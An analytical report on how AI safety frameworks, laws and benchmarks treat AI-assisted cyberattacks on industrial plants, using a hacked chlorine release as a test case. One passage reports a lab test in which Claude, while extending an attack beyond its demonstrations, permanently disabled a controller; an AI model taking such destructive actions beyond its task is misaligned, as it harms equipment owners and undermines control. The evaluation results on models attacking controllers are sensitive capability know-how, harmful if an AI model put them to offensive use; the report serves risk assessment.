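OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at the Critical level as able, given suitable tools and access, to find new software flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The description covers industrial systems if they are well protected, but it doesn't single them out.

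Google's cyber threshold is harder to interpret. It applies to a model that gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It covers any actor and any target. Version 3.1 introduced a glossary, but it doesn't define severe harm, and its entries for cyber and CBRN only repeat the descriptions of those domains.

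The best evidence that Google counts physical harm from cyberattacks is that its cyber and CBRN thresholds both require additional expected harm "at severe scale". The harm from a chemical attack is mostly physical, and it would be odd for the same phrase to include injuries in one threshold and exclude them in the other. Neither threshold gives a number, though, so an outsider can't tell whether fifty deaths would be enough.

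This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many elements were missing or underspecified. The study assessed general risk management in the 2025 versions, so it is not direct evidence about industrial attacks, but it suggests that reviewers should expect undefined terms.

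In one passage of its framework, Google seems to assume that the targets of an attack are ordinary software. It argues that, for a model at the cyber threshold, the benefits of very strict security against theft would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. That may be true for a web browser, which its maker can update overnight, but the argument is weaker for industrial plants, which install fixes much more slowly.

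Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. The company's summary of its commitments lists cybersecurity among the other domains it studies and assesses. A separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, formally addresses cyber risk. Anthropic published it in December 2025 to comply with California's law on frontier AI. It covers cyber offense and all four parts of CBRN, and sorts capabilities into tiers.

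A reviewer of one of Anthropic's models should therefore apply the four questions to the tiers in the compliance framework. Reading only the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would give the false impression that the company has no formal process for cyber risk. The summary in the Anthropic Transparency Hub is not enough either, because it lists the risks that the compliance framework covers but does not state which harms count toward a cyber tier.

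The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does have one general provision that could matter. Once a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That would include catastrophic harm through hacking. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own, and it applies only to very advanced models.

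Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still considers cyber a catastrophic risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it lists cyber among four such risks that it wants legislation to cover, and gives hospitals and the energy grid as examples of what needs protection.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also places these attacks in the cyber domain. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically begin by identifying the worst outcomes a model's hacking skills could lead to, such as "destructive attacks on critical infrastructure" and major economic damage from data breaches. They then have to decide which weaknesses and attacker intentions are in scope, and what tools, skills and resources an attack would need.

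This is guidance on method and doesn't set a threshold, but it makes it hard for a member company to claim that attacks on infrastructure are outside its responsibility. The precedents that the Frontier Model Forum suggests studying are less helpful. It mentions NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017, and the Morris Worm of 1988. Both spread through ordinary computers, so a team that studied only those two would learn a lot about how malware spreads but little about what an attacker needs to know about a particular plant.

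### Physical harm, digital skills

Even where a cyber threshold includes casualties, developers mostly judge whether a model has reached it by the model's hacking skills. Meta publishes the most detail about how it does this.

Meta starts with simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences. A model that solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, is rated "moderate or lower" and does not need the more realistic cyber tests. A model that does better goes on to harder exercises, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences. One way to reach the high rating is to complete at least one attack on a "corporate scale" network without setting off an alarm.

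These tests cover the first stage of the path and part of the second. None of the published examples requires a model to work out how an industrial process behaves, reprogram a controller or get past a safety system. The goals Meta mentions for its first scenario are ransom and the theft of a company's intellectual property. So the framework includes attacks with mass casualties and counts the casualties, but its published tests don't cover the part of the attack that causes them. Meta may run further tests that it doesn't describe.

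Two of Meta's provisions could narrow the gap. Its harder exercises include automating any step that its experts have identified as a bottleneck for attackers. If they decided that understanding the process was such a step, Meta would have a separate test of a model's ability to help with it. A reviewer could ask Meta whether its experts have decided this. Meta also treats a flaw in "popular" software as "critical" if exploiting it could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or major financial loss. A flaw in a widely used industrial controller could qualify, even if few people have heard of the product.

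An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw in a controller to alter it, as Stuxnet showed. A safety case that relies only on testing whether a model can find flaws would also miss a model that could explain which changes to a process would be dangerous.

Meta's framework mentions water treatment plants and power grids in a section on "physical autonomy", not in its cyber thresholds. Meta considers physical autonomy too poorly understood to set a threshold for it yet. The section covers AI that itself operates drones, robots or infrastructure and might cause harm on its own initiative or because someone attacked it. The example outcome is large-scale death, injury or property damage. The proposed test starts with whether a model can fly a simulated drone to a particular piece of furniture, which would not show whether it could help someone release chlorine from a tank through a cyberattack.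 A reviewer who searched the framework for "water" could easily mistake this passage for coverage of such attacks.

One advantage of relying on hacking skills is that a model that is very good at hacking will cross a cyber threshold whatever its users intend to attack. The safeguards that follow can then protect industrial plants along with other targets. For example, Anthropic lists "cyber-physical sabotage" among the uses that Claude Fable 5's automatic filters should always block. It defines this as manipulating physical processes by digital means, with power, water, oil and gas, transportation and medical devices as examples.

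The filters should also block security assessments of industrial control systems, including PLCs and safety instrumented systems. Anthropic classes these assessments as high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, and it plans to keep blocking them until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. Its list of blocked uses names the path from digital attack to physical harm far more clearly than the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* do.

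For a safety case, the list is evidence about safeguards, but it can't replace a threshold because it doesn't determine whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic also says the filters may change. The filters have to recognise a request as a cyber matter, too. That is easy when someone asks for help reprogramming a waterworks' pumps without permission, but a question about how pressure builds up in a chlorine line may come from a chemical engineering student.

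Conversely, a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at process engineering could remain below a cyber threshold and still give an experienced hacking group the engineering knowledge it lacked. This is probably less common than it sounds, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many technical subjects together. It could still happen if a developer trained a model heavily on industrial engineering, or restricted its hacking skills without restricting its other skills.

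### How the wording has changed since 2023

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google published its first version in May 2024, and Meta published its in February 2025. All four companies have revised their frameworks at least once.

Comparisons of developers' frameworks go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions current in November 2025, but Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced theirs. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after Astra had come close to the Critical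 cyber level. A safety case should therefore give the version and date of any framework it cites.

Meta made the change that matters most for industrial attacks. In April 2026 it changed its main standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios to whether it would "substantially contribute", which Meta explains as being a material factor in the outcome. Under the old standard, a developer could nearly always have answered no for an attack on a plant, because the attacker also needs access and, for a reliable result, matching equipment to test on. A model that supplied only the knowledge of the process that the attacker lacked could meet the new standard.

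Meta made its thresholds easier for a model to reach and, at the same time, relaxed the consequences of reaching them. The response to a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response at the high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

In its April 2026 revision, Google strengthened the protection it recommends against theft of models at the cyber threshold, with criminals and insiders in mind. It also created the lower level for CBRN but left cyber with a single level.

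Anthropic has narrowed the wording of its thresholds that cover chemical weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. The thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear threats, like cyber offense, now appear in the compliance framework.

OpenAI similarly has both a voluntary *Preparedness Framework* and a *Frontier Governance Framework* written for regulators. At both companies, the document written to satisfy the law lists more risks. A reviewer who reads only the better-known voluntary policy will find gaps in scope that the other document may fill.

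### The frameworks side by side

The last column gives the most natural reading for a chlorine release that an intruder causes by hacking into a plant.

| Threshold | Act | Object | Actor | Unit of harm | Chlorine release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber | Developing, preparing or executing a cyberattack | Any target | Anyone | "Severe scale", undefined | Included by general wording |
| Google, CBRN | Developing, preparing or executing a threat | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Low to medium resources | "Severe scale", undefined; a lower level for "significant" harm | Arguably included |
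| Anthropic, chemical and biological | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Weapon | People with basic training; well-resourced teams for new weapons | Catastrophe | Not included |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold in the voluntary policy; tiers for cyber offense in the compliance framework | See the tiers | See the tiers | See the tiers | Depends on the tiers |
| OpenAI, cyber | Exploiting unknown flaws, or assisting an intrusion | Well-defended systems; enterprise or industrial operations | Anyone | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Included if large enough |
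| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Creating a threat | Biological or chemical threat | Novices, at the lower level | Same as for cyber | Not included |
| Meta, cyber | Compromising an environment, exploiting software, or fraud | Environments with typical security; popular software | States and other groups, of high or low skill | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Included if large enough |
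| Meta, chemical and biological | Acquiring, producing or improving a weapon | Weapon | Low to high skill, depending on the outcome | Medium or high impact, with no casualty figure | Not included |

Meta and OpenAI both count people killed or hurt in their cyber thresholds, so the claim that such thresholds count only digital damage is wrong for them. It is probably wrong for Google too, though Google could settle the question by defining one phrase. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

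The claim that chemical thresholds count only help with weapons is much closer to the truth. It is accurate for Anthropic and Meta, and nearly accurate for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which refers to a "threat" instead of a weapon but still requires the attacker to create it. Google's wording is not limited to weapons, though its unpublished scenarios could limit the threshold to them in practice.

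A safety case covering this kind of attack will therefore usually have to rely on the cyber threshold. Evidence that a developer's model refuses to help make chlorine gas doesn't show that the model won't help cause the chlorine release.

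## Checking whether laws and treaties name the path

Developers choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them, but California, New York and the European Union have now defined some of the risks that developers must assess. These definitions are nearly as short as the thresholds, and a reviewer can compare them with an attack in the same way.

The test case is a person who uses a model's help to break into a waterworks and deliberately release its chlorine, killing 60 people.

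### California's SB 53

SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. It doesn't ban or license models. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what developers have to assess, and it appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws.

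The definition sets a level of harm and lists three kinds of model conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

- give "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
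- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Sixty deaths are enough, so the case depends on the model's conduct.

The weapons limb is wider than most developers' chemical thresholds because it covers release as well as creation. However, the thing released must be a "weapon", a term the act doesn't define. The limb covers someone releasing chlorine from a storage tank in order to kill if that use is enough to make the chlorine a chemical weapon, but not if a chemical weapon has to be made or prepared as one.

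"Expert-level assistance" is less of an obstacle because the wording doesn't limit the expertise to chemistry. Expert help with reprogramming the pumps therefore arguably counts as assistance in the release. A developer could reply that the act excludes information anyone can find in much the same form outside foundation models. That would exclude a controller's published manual, but not an attack the model had worked out for one particular waterworks.

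The cyberattack clause doesn't apply if a person directs the attack. If the person asks the model questions and types the commands, the model isn't the attacker. If an AI agent does the work but the person approves each step, the agent is under supervision. The clause could apply only if the person sets a goal and leaves the agent to pursue it. Even then, a developer could argue that choosing the target was a meaningful human intervention, and the act has no test for "meaningful". The clause may therefore cover a careless intruder but not one who supervises the model closely and may be more dangerous as a result.

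The third limb is a poor fit too, since the model is doing what its user wants. If the user tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer has lost some control, but the user, rather than the model, evaded that control. Reading the limb to cover this would turn nearly every successful misuse into a loss of control and make the other two limbs largely redundant.

Whether SB 53 covers the chlorine release therefore depends on the meaning of "weapon". A power cut leaves hardly any room for interpretation. Suppose the same person uses the same model to black out a region in winter, and 60 people die of cold. The risk isn't "catastrophic" under SB 53, however many people die, because nobody has released a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a human directed the attack. This gap may be unintended, since the legislature's findings at the start of the act list "artificial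 intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that concern it, without mentioning supervision. But while a court can use findings to help read an unclear phrase, it can't use them to remove a condition that the definition states plainly.

The gap also affects reporting. A developer must tell the state about harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days, but harm outside the definition doesn't trigger that duty. The act also has no routine way to close the gap. A state department must review some definitions every year, such as which models count as "frontier" (currently those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

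Some developers cover more than the law requires. The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for California have a general category for cyber offense, and its name doesn't limit it to unsupervised models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The test case would have fallen 40 deaths short of the casualty threshold. The weapons part of the definition covered "creation or use", and the part on criminal conduct already required the model to act without meaningful human intervention.

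The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows the Californian definition almost word for word, including all three limbs. Whether New York's law covers the chlorine release therefore also depends on the word "weapon", and neither state's law covers the human-directed power cut.

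The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A fall in a company's share price isn't property damage, so it doesn't count toward the billion-dollar figure.

New York also has a better chance of clarifying the ambiguous wording. The act creates an office that can make rules to implement it. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the act it recommends. A rule stating that deliberately releasing an industrial chemical counts as releasing a chemical weapon would probably settle the test case. The power cut would be harder to cover by rule, because that would require changing the definition itself.

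### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet that obligation. In the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess, two of which are relevant to the test case.

The CBRN risk covers enabling "attacks or accidents" and extends to the "release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". Since materials are included, nobody needs to decide whether the chlorine has become a weapon. The intruder's intention also matters less, because someone who meant only to stop the pumps but caused a release by mistake would still have caused a chemical accident. There is no exception for attacks that a human supervises.

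The cyber offence risk covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and the Code gives critical infrastructure as an example of a target. A coordinated attack on a power grid clearly qualifies. A crude attack on one small waterworks whose controllers can be reached from the internet may be neither large-scale nor sophisticated, even if it kills 60 people. This hardly matters for the chlorine release, because the CBRN risk also covers it. It matters more for a local loss of power or heating, which doesn't involve chemicals.

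The Code is somewhat difficult to read narrowly. Its glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, not a complete list, and signatories agree to resolve doubts about the listed risks in good faith, based on how likely and severe the harm is. They must also look for systemic risks beyond the four listed, starting from examples that include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. The model capabilities they should consider include the ability to control physical systems. *Recital 110* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, also lists the capacity to "interfere with critical infrastructure" separately from both cyber and CBRN capabilities.

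So the Code closes the scope gap for the chlorine release, which may fall under two of its risks. Measurement and testing are largely up to the developer. Signatories set their own risk tiers, with no common casualty figure. They must write scenarios for each risk and evaluate their models, using teams with relevant expertise. But the Code has no specific rule against setting every chemical scenario in a laboratory and every cyber scenario in an office network.

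However, the Commission's AI Office could object. It gained the power to enforce the obligations on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Serious incidents and critical infrastructure

After an attack, the relevant definition is that of a "serious incident" in the EU AI Act's *Article 3*. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes including a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

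A single death is enough, so the test case does not depend on the infrastructure wording. That wording matters when an attack cuts off a service without any proven deaths, but it covers only irreversible disruption. Engineers in Lviv restored the heating after about two days, so that disruption was reversible. An outage caused by destroyed transformers would be closer to irreversible, but most outages end eventually.

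The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 European Union directive. The definition covers any facility or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service, meaning a service crucial for such things as public health, safety or vital economic activity. The directive's annex lists drinking water, waste water, electricity, district heating and oil refining, but not chemical manufacturing. A chlorine tank at a waterworks is therefore very likely part of critical infrastructure, while an identical tank at a chemical factory may not be, though the general definition could be read to include it. The Code of Practice uses the AI Act's definitions, so the same uncertainty applies to its cyber risk. It matters less there because the Code refers to "critical systems" in general and mentions infrastructure only as an example.

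Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the event. Engineers at Petro Rabigh, for example, mistook the first shutdown for a mechanical fault.

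A model can help a criminal without malfunctioning. The word "incident" and the phrase "directly or indirectly" suggest that such misuse still counts, but there is little official guidance. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

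### Older law on toxic releases

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but only to determine what inspectors monitor. Chlorine isn't on the lists, yet international investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had carried out a chemical attack on Douma in 2018 by dropping cylinders of chlorine, which killed 43 people.

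The convention binds states, and each must make the same acts crimes for individuals. The United States did so in a 1998 statute that copies the purpose-based definition. A separate federal statute on weapons of mass destruction covers any weapon "designed or intended" to kill or seriously injure through the release of toxic chemicals. The word "intended" helps here because nobody designed the waterworks to hurt people, but the statute still requires a "weapon", which is the same problem as in SB 53. Florida's definition, in a 2017 text from the Florida House of Representatives, covers a "device or object" designed or intended to cause such harm, rather than a "weapon", which fits a little better because a tank is an object.

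California's own criminal law is the most explicit. Section 11417 of the Penal Code, as published by FindLaw, treats intentionally releasing a dangerous industrial chemical as using a weapon of mass destruction if the person releasing it means to cause harm and puts people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death. It doesn't matter who owned the chemical or how the person released it. The definition of such a weapon also covers non-explosive ways of using radioactive material to attack people. An "act" can qualify as well as a container, so the wording could describe the sabotage of a reactor.

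Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations that could release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. It covers only those installations, so chemical plants and waterworks have only the general protections that the laws of war give to civilians and civilian property. The rule applies only in armed conflicts between states and has exceptions for some installations that support military operations. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol. Hacking can count as an attack under the laws of war. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers, includes any cyber operation that could reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects.

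### Is a hacked chlorine tank a chemical weapon?

No court appears to have decided whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when an intruder releases it from a water treatment plant to poison people. The argument that it does rests on the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A toxic chemical can be a chemical weapon by itself, without a shell or a spray tank, and the definition applies wherever the chemical is, including in a factory. An intruder who controls the valves and intends to poison people does not intend the chlorine for water treatment.

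The case against is that the operator, not the intruder, possessed the chlorine, and held it for a lawful purpose and in a suitable quantity. Lawyers have also traditionally treated the bombing of a chemical plant as an attack on the plant, not as chemical warfare, even if gas escapes. A possible reply is that the purpose of the bombing matters. An air force that bombs a plant to stop it making explosives isn't using the plant's chemicals as a weapon, but one that bombs it to gas the neighbouring town arguably is.

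The US Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had put irritant chemicals on a former friend's door, car and mailbox, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 statute with using a chemical weapon. Six justices held that the statute didn't cover her conduct, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe it as chemical warfare, and partly because they doubted Congress had meant to take over prosecuting local assaults. They accepted that the statute does cover terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. Justice Scalia, however, thought the definition plainly covered any toxic chemical used for a purpose that wasn't peaceful, though he considered the statute unconstitutional as applied to Bond.

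A chlorine cloud that killed 60 people would probably satisfy both readings, because armies used chlorine in the First World War. But neither opinion dealt with someone who releases another person's chemicals remotely. A state court also doesn't have to give "chemical weapon" in SB 53 the meaning it has in a federal criminal statute.

California's Penal Code supports both sides. It shows that the legislature regards a deliberate industrial release as equivalent to using a weapon of mass destruction. But the definition applies only to one article of the code, and it shows that the legislature can mention industrial chemicals explicitly when it wants to include them, which it didn't do in SB 53. The findings in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11416* also list chemical weapons separately from "industrial or commercial chemicals" used as weapons, as if they were different things.

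The wider reading is the stronger one for a deliberate poisoning. It fits the convention and both readings in *Bond*, and it gives "release" in SB 53 a natural meaning. But it doesn't cover an intruder with some other aim, such as a criminal who shuts down a plant's pumps to demand a ransom and causes a leak by mistake. The intruders at the German steel mill may not have meant to damage the furnace, and crude attacks are especially likely to have effects that nobody planned. Some toxic releases that a model might contribute to would therefore fall outside the weapons limb even on the wider reading.

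### Gaps, overlaps and open questions

The table applies each text to the chlorine release, to the same release caused by mistake, and to the winter power cut. In every case a person directs the attack and 60 people die.

| Text | Deliberate chlorine release | Accidental chlorine release | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Depends on the meaning of "weapon" | Probably a gap | Gap |
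| EU Code of Practice | Covered as CBRN, and as cyber if large-scale and sophisticated | Same | Covered as cyber if large-scale and sophisticated |
| AI Act, serious incident | Covered if misuse counts as an incident | Same | Same |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US weapons of mass destruction statute | Depends on the meaning of "weapon" | Probably not covered | Not covered |
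| California Penal Code | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 56 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless it results from an attack on a listed installation that could release dangerous forces |

The last four rows concern the guilt of attackers or the conduct of states and don't require an AI developer to assess anything. They matter to a developer mainly as evidence of what "chemical weapon" means in the two American laws.

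A developer that sells its models in all three places could use the Code's wording to decide which attacks to assess and California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to decide how severe an attack must be to include. If it followed only the definitions in the two American laws, it could omit the power cut from its assessment and still comply with both.

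## Measuring how far AI helps

A developer may have a threshold that covers attacks on industrial plants, or a legal duty to assess the risk of such attacks, and still not know whether its model would help an attacker. In 2026, researchers published several tests of AI models on industrial systems, and governments and security companies described intrusions in which attackers used AI. Each test and intrusion covers only part of the path to physical harm.

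### Matching evidence to stages

The path has six stages: entry, movement to the control network, learning the process, altering control, defeating protection, and the physical consequence. A test is evidence only about the stages that the model had to complete. A reviewer has to identify these from where the model started and what the testers gave it. For example, the test doesn't measure the model's ability to gain entry if it started with a connection to a controller, or its ability to work out which temperature was dangerous if the testers told it.

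Failures need the same careful interpretation. If a model gets stuck in the office network, it never reaches the controllers, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled them. A safety case can't cite that failure as evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The tests described below show what a model can do alone or with an expert's help. None of them measured uplift, because none compared people who had a model with similar people who didn't, so a reviewer has to judge how much of this an attacker could have done without the model.

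### The UK's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with planted weaknesses where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step. Every range starts with the attacker already inside the network, so none of them tests whether a model can break in.

The range that AISI reports on most, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and includes no industrial process. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. A model that takes over the whole network has shown that it can move through an office network. This ability is useful to someone attacking a plant, but the attacker would still have to reach the equipment that runs the physical process.

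The industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners, could not complete it. The model got stuck on the range's office systems, and AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the office steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

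Within weeks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but it does show that a model can complete Cooling Tower. It also shows that a test of an early version of a model can be out of date before the model has a successor.

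In June, Anthropic published AISI's findings on Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. Mythos 5 matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, succeeding in six of ten attempts, but did not complete Cooling Tower. It reached two of Cooling Tower's seven milestones, both in the industrial part.

Chance could explain the difference. If each model had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, two equally able models would split three successes this unevenly about one time in five. AISI had also tested early versions of Mythos 5 and drew "no strong conclusion" about how well the model could attack industrial systems on its own, and developers shouldn't draw one either. The result still shows that a model's score on an office network is a poor guide to its score on an industrial one.

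All of AISI's ranges are easier than a well-defended plant, because nobody watches the network and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. AISI has built a harder office range, "Doing Life", with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences. By June no model had completed it, though the best had reached step 21 of 23. An alarm can matter even more in a plant than in an office. The intruders at Petro Rabigh, for example, lost their access because they tripped the safety controllers. Some small utilities, however, may have nobody watching their networks, as in Cooling Tower.

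AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, and expects a higher limit to improve results. An attacker who can spend more than AISI's test budget could therefore do better with the same model.

### From a controller to a physical effect

When a model fails in the office part of a range, researchers learn little about how it would do in the later stages, so some start the model at the controller. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers, running real control programs, to simulations of industrial processes. They simulated only the tanks and heaters, so that nothing would break.

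The model began with a network connection to one controller. The researchers told it what the process was and which dangerous condition to cause, such as an overheated vessel, and let it see some readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller, identify the stored values that affected the process, and work out how to change them. A run counted as a success only if the process stayed in the dangerous condition for 30 seconds. The model had an hour and 100 actions to achieve this.

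Zhou and colleagues tried every combination of five models, four controllers and four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs. The four processes were the level in a single tank, a heating process, a process combining level and temperature, and four linked tanks. The models succeeded in 75 runs, or 31 percent.

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Controller and process pairs with at least one success, out of 16 |
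|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

The 165 failures fall mostly into two groups. In 98 runs the model never read any data from the controller, nearly always because it couldn't work out how to communicate with one of two products. In another 62 it changed a value that the process used but could not cause and sustain the dangerous condition. Only five runs failed between those points. Once a model could read from a controller, it could almost always interfere with the process in some way.

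GPT-5.5, the best model, failed differently from the other four. It changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and succeeded in 38 of those 40. The other models changed a relevant value in 97 runs but succeeded in only 37 of them. GPT-5.5 therefore had little trouble steering the process, and most of its failures came from being unable to communicate with the controller. We would expect the opposite from a model that was good at computers and poor at engineering.

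Zhou and colleagues also repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed readings of the process, and successes rose from 38 to 57. An intruder who had taken over an operator's screen would have readings like these.

*PLCBench* tests only part of an attack. The models did not have to enter a network or cross from the office network to the plant network. The laboratory controllers were set up to accept changes, and no operator was watching. The protection was part of the control program, with no separate safety system or relief valve behind it, and in several cases the dangerous condition began before the protection was due to act. The study therefore covers altering control and part of learning the process. It tests defeating protection only slightly, and it doesn't measure damage or injury.

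The other large test of this kind, *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), gave five models 81 tasks from the digital substations that switch and protect power lines. In 60 tasks the model had to answer questions about engineering files or recorded network traffic. In the other 21 it had to act on an imitation of a live device, for example by opening a circuit breaker or changing a protection setting.

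Results on the live tasks depended heavily on the tools the models had. GPT-5.1 scored 60 percent with ordinary tools and 98 percent with tools that Keppler and colleagues had written for substation equipment. Qwen3.5, a freely downloadable Chinese model, went from 26 to 82 percent. A developer that tests its model without such tools could therefore seriously underestimate how much it would help a prepared attacker.

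*CritBench* uses imitation devices with no electricity flowing, and it counts a task as solved when the device records the new setting, whether or not a real grid would have lost power. Some tasks involve protective devices, which makes it one of the few tests to cover any part of defeating protection, but changing one setting is much simpler than defeating the protection of a whole plant. GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.5, so its scores are best read as a minimum for current models.

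### One controller and 2,520 plans

In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported a laboratory test in which Claude helped a researcher break into a single general-purpose industrial controller made by WAGO. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive linked the test to recent attacks on American water utilities, but the test did not involve a water system or a controller made specially for one.

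Forescout already had a working attack on a closely related controller and wanted Claude to adapt it. Claude succeeded, but only after a researcher steered it out of dead ends, supplied missing technical context and switched to a stronger version of the model. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $536. Once Claude had control of the device, it produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. It then permanently disabled the controller while trying to extend the attack.

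The uplift for an expert was probably zero or negative. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job sooner and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the equipment. The test is weaker evidence of what a non-expert could do, because an expert helped throughout. It also had only one target and used Claude Opus 4.6, which completed fewer steps of The Last Ones than Mythos Preview.

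An attacker who relied on Claude in the same way at a working plant might also ruin a controller and cause physical harm by accident, for example by stopping a pump or a burner. The intruders at the German steel mill may also have damaged the furnace by accident.

Frenos, another company that sells security products, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial targets. It gave them information about the targets and asked them to assemble the steps of an attack with a particular objective, according to the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, and three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

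The other figures are harder to interpret. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded in 18 to 32 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded in 36 percent, and the best American one in 5 percent. The frontier models may have refused many of the requests, or the task may have suited some models for reasons unrelated to general ability. Outsiders can't check these explanations because Frenos did not name any of the ten models.

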